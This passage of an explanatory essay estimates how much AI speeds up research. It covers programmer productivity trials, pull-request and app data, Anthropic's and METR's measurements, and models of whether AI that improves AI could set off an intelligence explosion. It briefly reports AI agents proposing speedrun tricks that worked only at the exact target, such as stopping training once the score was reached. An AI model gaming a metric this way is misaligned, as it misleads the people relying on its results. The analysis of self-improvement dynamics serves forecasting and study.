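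The same limit applies to the broader model in *AI in Science*. Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages (finding a question, finding an idea, designing something to test, and testing it) and multiply the productivities of the stages. A tenfold improvement at any one stage would therefore make the whole process ten times as productive, but the productivities of the first three stages are probabilities, which can't rise above 1. A team that already finds a good question half the time can at most double its success at that stage. Large gains have to come from stages where most attempts fail, such as the search for a useful molecule.

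In materials science, AI can identify promising candidates, but someone still has to make them and test whether they work. GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, assessed more than two million possible crystal structures and predicted that 380,000 would be stable. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million simulations to look for materials that could capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics said the materials the team identified would not bind carbon dioxide well enough. A team member replied that the project had aimed to try out better methods, not to settle on particular materials.

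Better predictions therefore make testing capacity more valuable, and Agrawal and colleagues warn in their 2023 paper that much of the gain may be lost without large investments in it. Faster tests are especially useful when the laboratory runs them one after another. They mention "self-driving labs", in which AI proposes an experiment, a robot carries it out, and AI uses the result to choose the next one. Such laboratories would also automate testing, at least for chemicals and materials.

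### Knowing more than one person can

AI may also combine ideas from different fields in ways that specialists overlook. According to Benjamin Jones, the Wright brothers designed an aircraft by themselves, whereas a modern jet engine draws on about 30 PhD disciplines. He presented a study showing that when researchers move further from their earlier work, their papers and patents tend to have less impact, and that this effect has grown since the 1970s. An AI system trained on the literature of every field could suggest to a cancer researcher a method from materials science that nobody in the laboratory has heard of.

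It is unclear whether scientists use AI in this way. Agrawal and colleagues report two large studies. One found that AI-assisted research covered a nearly 5 percent narrower range of topics, but the other found that scientists who searched the literature with AI drew on more varied work. AI needs data to learn from, so it may attract researchers to subjects that already have plenty of data.

Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgement to remain indispensable for some stages of research over roughly the next ten years, especially where data are scarce. They illustrate what is hard for AI with the ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to guess a rule from two or three examples. But they report that the best AI scores on the original puzzles rose from about 9 percent in early 2024 to 87.5 percent by the end of that year. On a harder second version, AI had reached 54 percent by January 2026,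 compared with 60 percent for an individual person. Given such fast progress, it seems risky to assume that human judgement will remain indispensable for ten years.

### The marginal returns to intelligence

In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed asking "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" He called this the marginal returns to intelligence. Benjamin Jones took up the question with a model in which improving the machines speeds up research less and less if the range of automated tasks stays the same. With his illustrative figures, the first doubling of machine quality speeds up progress by 23 percent, but once machines are 100 times as good as today's, another doubling adds less than 3 percent.

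The model treats the quality of machines and the range of tasks they can do as separate, but more intelligence usually increases both. A system that reasons better may also be able to plan an experiment or operate a robot, which a weaker system could not do at all. The returns to intelligence could then rise for a while, as each advance opens up new tasks, and fall again once only physical work and waiting remained.

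Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration. If θ is −1 and the starting point is Benjamin Jones's illustrative laboratory, even infinitely good machines would have to take over about 53 percent of the tasks that people now do to achieve this. The figure is about 30 percent if θ is −1/2, and 85 percent if tasks can't substitute for one another. With θ at −1, millions of brilliant AI systems in a data centre would therefore fall short if more than half of those tasks had to happen outside a computer.

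Better choices about what to test would lower this threshold. If these choices doubled the number of successes from the same research effort, automation would have to supply only the remaining factor of five. With θ at −1, machines would then need to take over about a third of people's tasks instead of 53 percent. That makes Amodei's prediction easier to believe as a statement about progress per dollar. His timescale of 5 to 10 years is harder to accept for medicine. If a decisive trial takes five years, there is time for only one or two rounds, so AI would have to choose most of the right treatments before seeing how patients responded to earlier ones.

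## How much has AI raised research output so far?

Amodei's tenfold acceleration is a forecast. Measured gains are smaller, and they shrink as the measure gets closer to a finished result. Programmers who adopt AI write many times as much code as before, but they release only about 30 percent more software. Most of the evidence comes from programming, because programmers leave a dated record of nearly everything they do. This evidence applies most directly to AI research, much of which is programming, and much less to laboratory science.

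### Time per task

The most careful early measurement found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Because they listed the tasks before the toss, they could not improve the result by splitting work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

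The programmers did not notice the slowdown. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent before they started, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. The economists and machine-learning experts METR surveyed had predicted a cut of nearly 40 percent.

Earlier experiments found that AI made people 21 to 56 percent faster at artificial exercises, such as writing a very basic web server. The projects in METR's trial, by contrast, averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards, and the programmers already knew the code well, so AI could help them less. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or to later AI systems.

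In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (range: 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and that the new recruits took 4 percent less (range: 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Neither result is statistically distinguishable from no effect.

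METR considers the second trial unreliable because by then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of the participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 10 percent of the time on eight of them and 90 percent on the other two. The overall saving is 26 percent, but if the programmer holds back the two tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will find a saving of 10 percent.

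The trial therefore probably understates the gain, but nobody can tell by how much. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. And time per task is becoming hard to define, since programmers who hand a job to an AI agent often work on something else while they wait.

### What people report about themselves

In the spring of 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, AI researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

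The two questions differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days. That is a large speedup, but without AI the researcher would not have built the dashboard, because it wasn't worth two days. The answers about value are therefore the better guide to researchers' effectiveness, which is e in the idea production function.

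Even those answers may be too high. In the first trial, people overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

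However, the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because it had an AI system guess the salaries. Respondents also thought their gain from AI had grown from 1.3 times in March 2025 to 2 times a year later, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's two trials also point to an increase, but the estimate of its size depends on respondents' memory.

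### More code than people can review

Company records avoid the problem of self-reports. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of it. The company put no limit on its engineers' use of AI, so the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

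Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI accounts for only part of that increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Only about 12 percent of this effect came when a developer first used AI, and the rest built up as the developer used it more.

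The estimate depends on the method. Two other statistical techniques, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give gains of about 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent gain could be due to chance. He and colleagues think these techniques understate an effect that grows with use. The factor of 1.46 could itself be too low, because the comparison behind it removes any benefit that reached everyone at once, such as a better AI model. But it could be too high if developers used AI heavily because they had more work to do.

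He et al. conclude that the extra work was real and that the engineers were not simply gaming the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas it would have shrunk if the engineers had split their work into more pieces. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole. He et al. note that none of these checks measures the value of the extra code.

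AI raised output by 44 percent in software projects begun since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This difference may help explain why the experts in METR's first trial, who worked on large and mature projects, gained nothing.

The company's spending on one of its AI tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. If AI accounts for a factor of 1.46, each extra pull request cost roughly $60 in Claude Code fees, which is little compared with an engineer's pay. The greater burden was on reviewers. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89 to 68 percent, with automated reviews making up the difference, and the share on which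 a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

So far this has done no visible harm. The share of changes that the company's engineers undid did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures are coarse and would miss code that works now but is hard to build on later.

Open-source AI research shows a milder version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in public AI research projects and found traces of AI in 17 percent of them by the end of the period. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without traces of AI, the same as before AI agents existed. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific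 contributors probably account for much of it.

### From code to software that people use

A pull request is only a step towards a usable program. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers from writing code to releasing software. They combined public records from GitHub, the website where most programmers store their projects, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

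The table shows how much each kind of output had grown once developers had adopted all three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Measure | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
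| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

These gains were measured among people who chose to adopt AI, and people may adopt a tool just when they have a lot to build. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. Their factor of 2.5 for pull requests is well above He and colleagues' 1.46, which may be partly because the two studies use different comparisons. He and colleagues compare developers with coworkers in the same month, whereas Demirer and colleagues compare output with a year earlier, so anything else that raised output during that year counts as an effect of AI.

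The decline from one row to the next is more informative than any single figure. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the human work that each stage adds. Someone has to decide whether changes fit together, test the result and judge whether it is ready for users, and AI has sped up this work much less than it has sped up writing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. With that elasticity, if the two are equally important and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 26 percent whether the amount of code increases tenfold or a hundredfold.

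That elasticity is lower than the one half that Benjamin Jones assumed for research, so the bottleneck is tighter. In his formula for machines that do half the tasks perfectly and for free, the greatest possible speed-up falls from fourfold to about 2.5-fold. But the elasticity is an estimate for software and for the tools of 2022 to 2026. A system whose code needed no review would remove the human review stage instead of adding to its queue.

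Apart from bottlenecks, gains also shrink because people write code they would not have bothered with before when code becomes easier to write. The extra lines and projects are worth less on average than the old ones, as the researcher's dashboard was. Faster review would relieve a bottleneck, but it would not make a marginal project more valuable.

Demirer and colleagues also studied the release and use of finished apps. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, a little in Google's Play Store, and hardly at all on SourceForge, a site for free software. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, summarises this as no matching increase in downloads or user reviews. A growing share of new apps fail to attract even a modest audience.

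This is weaker evidence against AI than it seems. People have limited time for apps, so total use might stay flat even if the apps got better. New apps also take time to find users, and the data leave out software companies write for themselves, including nearly all the software AI laboratories use in their own research. The app store data do show, however, that the large increase in new code has not yet produced a comparable increase in software that many people want.

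### Anthropic's figures for its own research

The AI laboratories know more than anyone about how AI affects AI research, but they have a stake in the answer. The most detailed account, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses the company's own figures. Claude, Anthropic's AI system, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

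Anthropic concedes that the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied wrote 17 times as many lines of code but released 30 percent more software, so a large rise in lines can accompany a small rise in results. Anthropic's measure is stricter, since it counts only lines that became part of its software. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that programmers overestimate their gains.

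Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The job had been put off because it wasn't worth four years of anyone's time, so the estimate doesn't mean that Anthropic gained four years of research.

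The results closest to research come from two experiments. In the first, which Anthropic repeats for every new model, Claude rewrites the code that trains a small AI model to make it run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and warns against expecting the same gain in real training.

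The other experiment tested whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Without help, the strong model learns only as much as its weak supervisor can teach it, but it does much better when given correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between these two levels of performance in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, so its value outside the experiment is still unclear.

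Choosing what to do next remains harder for AI. Anthropic had its models suggest what to do at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. A model with these results could be useful for advising researchers, but would be a poor replacement for them.

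Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, as at the company that He and colleagues studied, and that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. That makes it hard to infer how much faster its research as a whole has become. Outsiders can look instead at how fast AI systems improve. The length of the tasks they can complete used to double about every seven months and has more recently doubled about every four. But computing power and the number of human researchers have also grown, so this speedup doesn't show how much AI contributed.

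### The price of a one percent improvement

METR (2026) tried to compare AI systems and people by cost, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. (Trammell suggested the same training problem for measuring crowding.) Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. The speedrun suits this comparison because people have already worked hard on it, so an AI system can't make the easy gains it could make on unpolished code.

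METR interviewed two of the most productive contestants and had an AI system estimate the work behind every step. Both methods suggested that a 1 percent improvement now takes a person very roughly 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then let six AI models work alone on the March 2026 record over five days, each with up to $10,000 to spend on its own running costs and on experiments.

When METR repeated the measurements, the apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise. The two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5 percent and 1 percent faster, respectively. At the human rate of progress per dollar, $10,000 would have made training 4 percent faster.

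METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which people and AI achieve the same improvement. AI is cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8, $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and zero for the weakest models. It exists because AI agents make quick gains at first and then almost stop, while people keep finding improvements. METR compares this to a robot that picks apples cheaply but reaches only the low branches, so running it a second time does not double the harvest.

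The exact figures depend heavily on the cost of human work. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1 percent, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The comparison is also somewhat biased against the AI models. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's set-up encouraged the agents to run too many. METR left out what people spend on experiments, although the two contestants spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records. METR thinks cheaper experiments would not have helped the agents find much more.

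The quality of the ideas matters more than their price for judging progress. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the agents' ideas, and these provided 60 percent of the gain from Opus 4.8 and half of the gain from GPT-5.5. The maintainer rejected some ideas because they worked only at the exact target, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached the required score. Most of the rest adjusted settings, which the maintainer considered less useful for other models. The maintainer singled out GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data as a good idea.

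In an earlier note, METR (2026) sorted the records by where their ideas came from and found that human contestants had made deep advances as well as small ones. One example is Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training, which originated in the contest and which researchers elsewhere have since widely adopted. None of the agents' improvements in METR's test looks likely to be adopted that widely.

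The contest also provides an estimate of β. As training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, the labour needed for each 1 percent improvement hardly changed, which implies a β of about zero. METR doubts that the labour requirement would stay constant over a wider range. It was lower earlier in the contest, when contestants were still importing methods from elsewhere and each 1 percent took only about $200 of labour, although the people who had invented those methods bore most of the real cost.

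METR's test did not include three newer models, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, according to The Decoder's news report *METR introduces a new metric*. The tested models went from no real gain to 1.5 percent within about a year, so the newer ones could well do better. METR also tested AI only by itself, whereas researchers usually work with it. A person who supplied the ideas and left the testing to agents might achieve far more than either alone, but nobody has yet run that experiment.

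### More papers, and perhaps not more science

Outside software, scientific papers are the easiest research output to count. In a 2026 *Nature* study of 41 million papers, Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't and receive nearly five times as many citations. They also found that AI-assisted research covers a nearly 5 percent narrower range of topics.

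A factor of three can't be the effect of AI alone. Productive scientists with large teams are more likely to try new methods. He and colleagues found a similar pattern among programmers at one company, where the earliest adopters had produced far more than their coworkers before they used AI. The papers also go back decades, so much of the AI in them is older machine learning that has little in common with today's agents.

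One study that seemed to solve this problem has been discredited. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that an AI tool introduced at random in a company's materials laboratory had raised the number of new materials discovered by 44 percent. Newspapers and economists cited the figure widely. In 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research, so the figure is not reliable evidence.

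AlphaFold is a better-documented success. Iyer notes in *Does AI speed up research?*, a commentary by two research assistants, that scientists had worked out about 170,000 protein structures by experiment in 50 years, and that more than 200 million predicted structures now exist. That is over a thousand times as many, but useful discoveries about proteins have not increased a thousandfold. Within a year of AlphaFold 2, laboratories were using predicted structures to interpret their measurements and to decide which experiments were worth running, but the experiments themselves take about as long as before.

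Clinical trials of AI-discovered drugs show a similar loss between stages. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues counted 24 that had completed the first phase of testing, which is mainly about safety. Of these, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. Ten had completed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and four succeeded, which is about normal. Ten drugs are too few to be conclusive, but if the pattern held, AI would so far have made drugs safer or easier for the body to absorb without making researchers much better at choosing which part of a disease to attack.

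Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that AI could even slow scientific progress. They say the number of papers has grown enormously over the past century, while the rate of real progress has not. If scientists are short of attention and understanding, more papers make the shortage worse. They compare this to adding lanes to a road when the delay is at the tollbooth. They also worry that scientists will use AI to make predictions in fields they don't understand, and so keep wrong theories for longer. For example, an astronomer who believed that the sun goes round the earth could have used AI to make the theory fit the observations better and better.

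Peer review is already under strain. According to Iyer, it now takes more than 100 days on average, and over 70 percent of scholars decline invitations to review because the paper lies outside their specialism. Iyer describes a model by Bergstrom and Gross in which tired reviewers make more mistakes, so weak papers have a better chance and authors submit more of them, which tires reviewers further. AI makes passable papers easier to write, which also encourages more submissions.

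AI can also help with reviewing papers. Iyer mentions a service that checks a paper's mathematics and references in under an hour for $50, which leaves human reviewers free to judge whether the work matters. It is an open question whether such tools can keep up with the number of papers being written. AI has so far helped authors more than reviewers, and a paper that one person can write still needs independent experts, who have to be found and persuaded to review it.

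Narayanan and Kapoor's historical argument is weaker than their warning about attention. If ideas were getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues concluded, a growing volume of research would also yield only steady progress. In that case the additional papers kept progress from slowing rather than holding science back. AlphaFold also counts against the claim that prediction without understanding leads nowhere. Biologists lack a full theory of how proteins fold, but they have put AlphaFold's predictions to use because they can check predicted structures in the laboratory. Relying on prediction alone is riskier in fields such as the social sciences, where a wrong prediction about a policy's effects may take years to come to light.

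## Can AI that improves AI outrun diminishing returns?

AlphaFold made many biologists more productive, but what they learn about proteins does not produce a better AlphaFold. AI research is different because a better AI system can help develop the next one. Researchers' effectiveness (e) then rises as they improve the technology.

### A workforce that improves itself

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers the extreme case in which AI does all AI research and the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. Every further gain must then come from software progress, such as better training methods, data or programs for connecting a model to its tools.

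Software progress can strengthen the research workforce in two ways. If a system of a given ability needs half as much computing power, the laboratory can run twice as many copies. If the laboratory instead uses the gain to train a more able system, each copy does better research. Chips have a similar feedback loop, since engineers use computers to design new ones. But factories have to produce new chips before anyone can use them, whereas a laboratory can use better software almost immediately.

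The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The explosion might not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Full automation would start with a jump in the effective number of researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large it would be. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost no more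 to run than today's.

### Why the threshold is r = 1

The jump raises the speed of progress once. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on λ and β. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, research input is proportional to technology, so e·S = k × A for some constant k. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × (k·A)^λ = constant × A^(λ−β)

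Growth speeds up as technology improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Since r is λ divided by β, the dividing line is r = 1.

The definition of r gives the same result. A lasting doubling of research input eventually yields r doublings of technology, and in a fully automated laboratory each doubling of technology doubles research input. If r is 2, one doubling of input leads to two doublings of technology, which lead to four more. If r is one half, the first gain is half a doubling, the next is a quarter, and later gains shrink toward zero.

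The table shows three hypothetical laboratories with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, 1 and 2. In each, software takes a year to double the first time.

| Doubling of technology | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 1 year |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 2 years |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 4 years |
| Tenth | half a month | 12 months | 512 years |
| All ten together | 3.3 years | 10 years | 1,023 years |

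An r below 1 still allows a large burst of progress. If automation also multiplies the third laboratory's research input by ten on the first day, its first three doublings take about eight months in total instead of seven years. Progress still slows, but software is eight times as good after those eight months.

### Estimates of r for AI software

Nobody has observed a fully automated laboratory, so researchers estimate r from data on research done by people. When technology grows at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if software efficiency doubles every six months and the number of researchers doubles every nine months, r is 1.5.

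To measure software progress, Forethought uses studies of how much less computing power a newer system needs to match an older one. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Efficiency doubled every four to six months for translation and about every eight months for language models, with a plausible range of five to 14 months for the latter. The cost of running a language model of given performance halved about every 3.6 months, but cheaper hardware and lower profit margins account for part of that. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of six months for language models. They measure research input by the number of human researchers in each field, and conclude that software has probably improved faster than that input has grown.

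Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who compare growth in the number of people who have published papers in a field with the field's software progress. Ho and Whitfill's central values of r are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, presents some of these results alongside others, including estimates for computer vision by Davidson and Houlden (2025) and for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues (2024).

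| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | Several fields | – | 1–4 |

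Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90 percent intervals, and only the one for language models is entirely above 1. The data therefore fit accelerating progress somewhat better than slowing progress, but they don't rule out either.

Counting authors is a weak measure of research input because it misses company researchers who publish nothing and depends on which fields are included. Language models use ideas from neighbouring fields, such as residual connections, which became popular in image recognition. Leaving out a neighbouring field doesn't bias the estimate of r if that field grew at the same rate as those counted. If it grew more slowly, leaving it out overstates the growth in research input and makes the estimate of r too low.

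Software progress is also hard to measure. The estimates use how efficiently models are trained, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how efficiently they run. The estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often helped more on particular kinds of task than a fivefold increase in training compute. Including these improvements would raise r.

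The most serious bias probably goes the other way. Computing power grew very fast during the years these data cover, and some software ideas help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large models much more than small ones. Part of the measured software progress may therefore be due to bigger computers, and Chan and colleagues accept that r would then be lower if hardware were fixed, which is the case their argument is about. Accounting for the computing power that experiments need reduces r further.

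### Ten times the pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results over the three fields to show how fast an explosion could be. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before.

They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the training efficiency of language models. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings. Rounding up to nine, the total time is

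4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation leaves out the first-day jump in the workforce, which would make everything happen sooner. Chan and colleagues say it also leaves out every bottleneck.

Its least credible estimate is a λ of 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers working at the same time make progress 2.6 times as fast. This conflicts with other evidence that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Sequeira and Neves found an average λ of about 0.2, and Azoulay and colleagues' study of windfall grants gave 0.44. Tadepalli's model and the standard growth models allow at most 1. One likely explanation is that the number of authors grew alongside computing power, so the estimate attributes some gains from computing power to researchers.

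With λ reduced to 1 and β still 1.01, r is 0.99 and progress no longer accelerates. Each doubling takes slightly longer than the last, so after nine doublings, which take about 42 months, software is improving a little more slowly than at the start.

This does not refute the case for an explosion, because the data give a better estimate of r than of λ or β separately. If the estimate of r is right and λ is too high, then β must be too high as well. The table compares the possibilities, keeping the first doubling at 4.5 months and rounding up to whole doublings.

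| Assumption | λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until growth is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| Lower λ, same β | 1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 101% | never |
| Lower λ, same r | 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| Much lower λ, same r | 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 44 months |

Duplicated work therefore delays the explosion if r really is 1.39. It prevents the explosion only if it also means that r is lower than it seems.

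### More AI researchers or abler ones

The calculation also assumes that any software improvement increases research input proportionally, whether it makes AI cheaper to run or more capable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

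His model divides AI research into tasks, as Aghion and colleagues do for research in general, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. (Doing a task better counts as efficiency in this model, although most people would call it capability.)

On fixed hardware, an explosion in the model requires AI to become both more efficient and more capable. Efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers, much as population growth increases the number of human ones, but if only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the same computers have to cover all of them, so the AI workforce does not grow. An explosion requires returns above 1 for both kinds of progress,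 and the lower of the two returns determines how fast it proceeds. AI never has to do every task, as long as the share left to people keeps shrinking fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI systems, meaning the work they do per unit of computing power, grows about 2.5-fold each year, while the research staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. The continuously compounded growth rates are 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for staff, and dividing the first by the second gives returns of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. The 0.92 comes mainly from a small set of freely available models over a short period, so he combines it with three estimates of training efficiency.

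For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of its growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. This gives returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

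The estimate for capability looks too optimistic. If each doubling removed 60 percent of the remaining human work, that work would shrink by more than 90 percent a year from software and hardware combined. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted by Chan and colleagues, the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The rest of the work therefore shrank by a quarter in five months. Putting that rate into Tadepalli's formula gives capability returns of about 1. Anthropic's figures describe what AI does, which may lag behind what it could do, so the true returns may lie between 1 and the original estimate.

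Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of input values from the ranges he considers plausible. In 49 percent of them, both returns exceeded 1. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the draws. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

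### The time between rounds

The equation for growth treats the loop as continuous, with each improvement immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and deploy a system before it can contribute. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one round the generation time and shows that it changes the mathematics.

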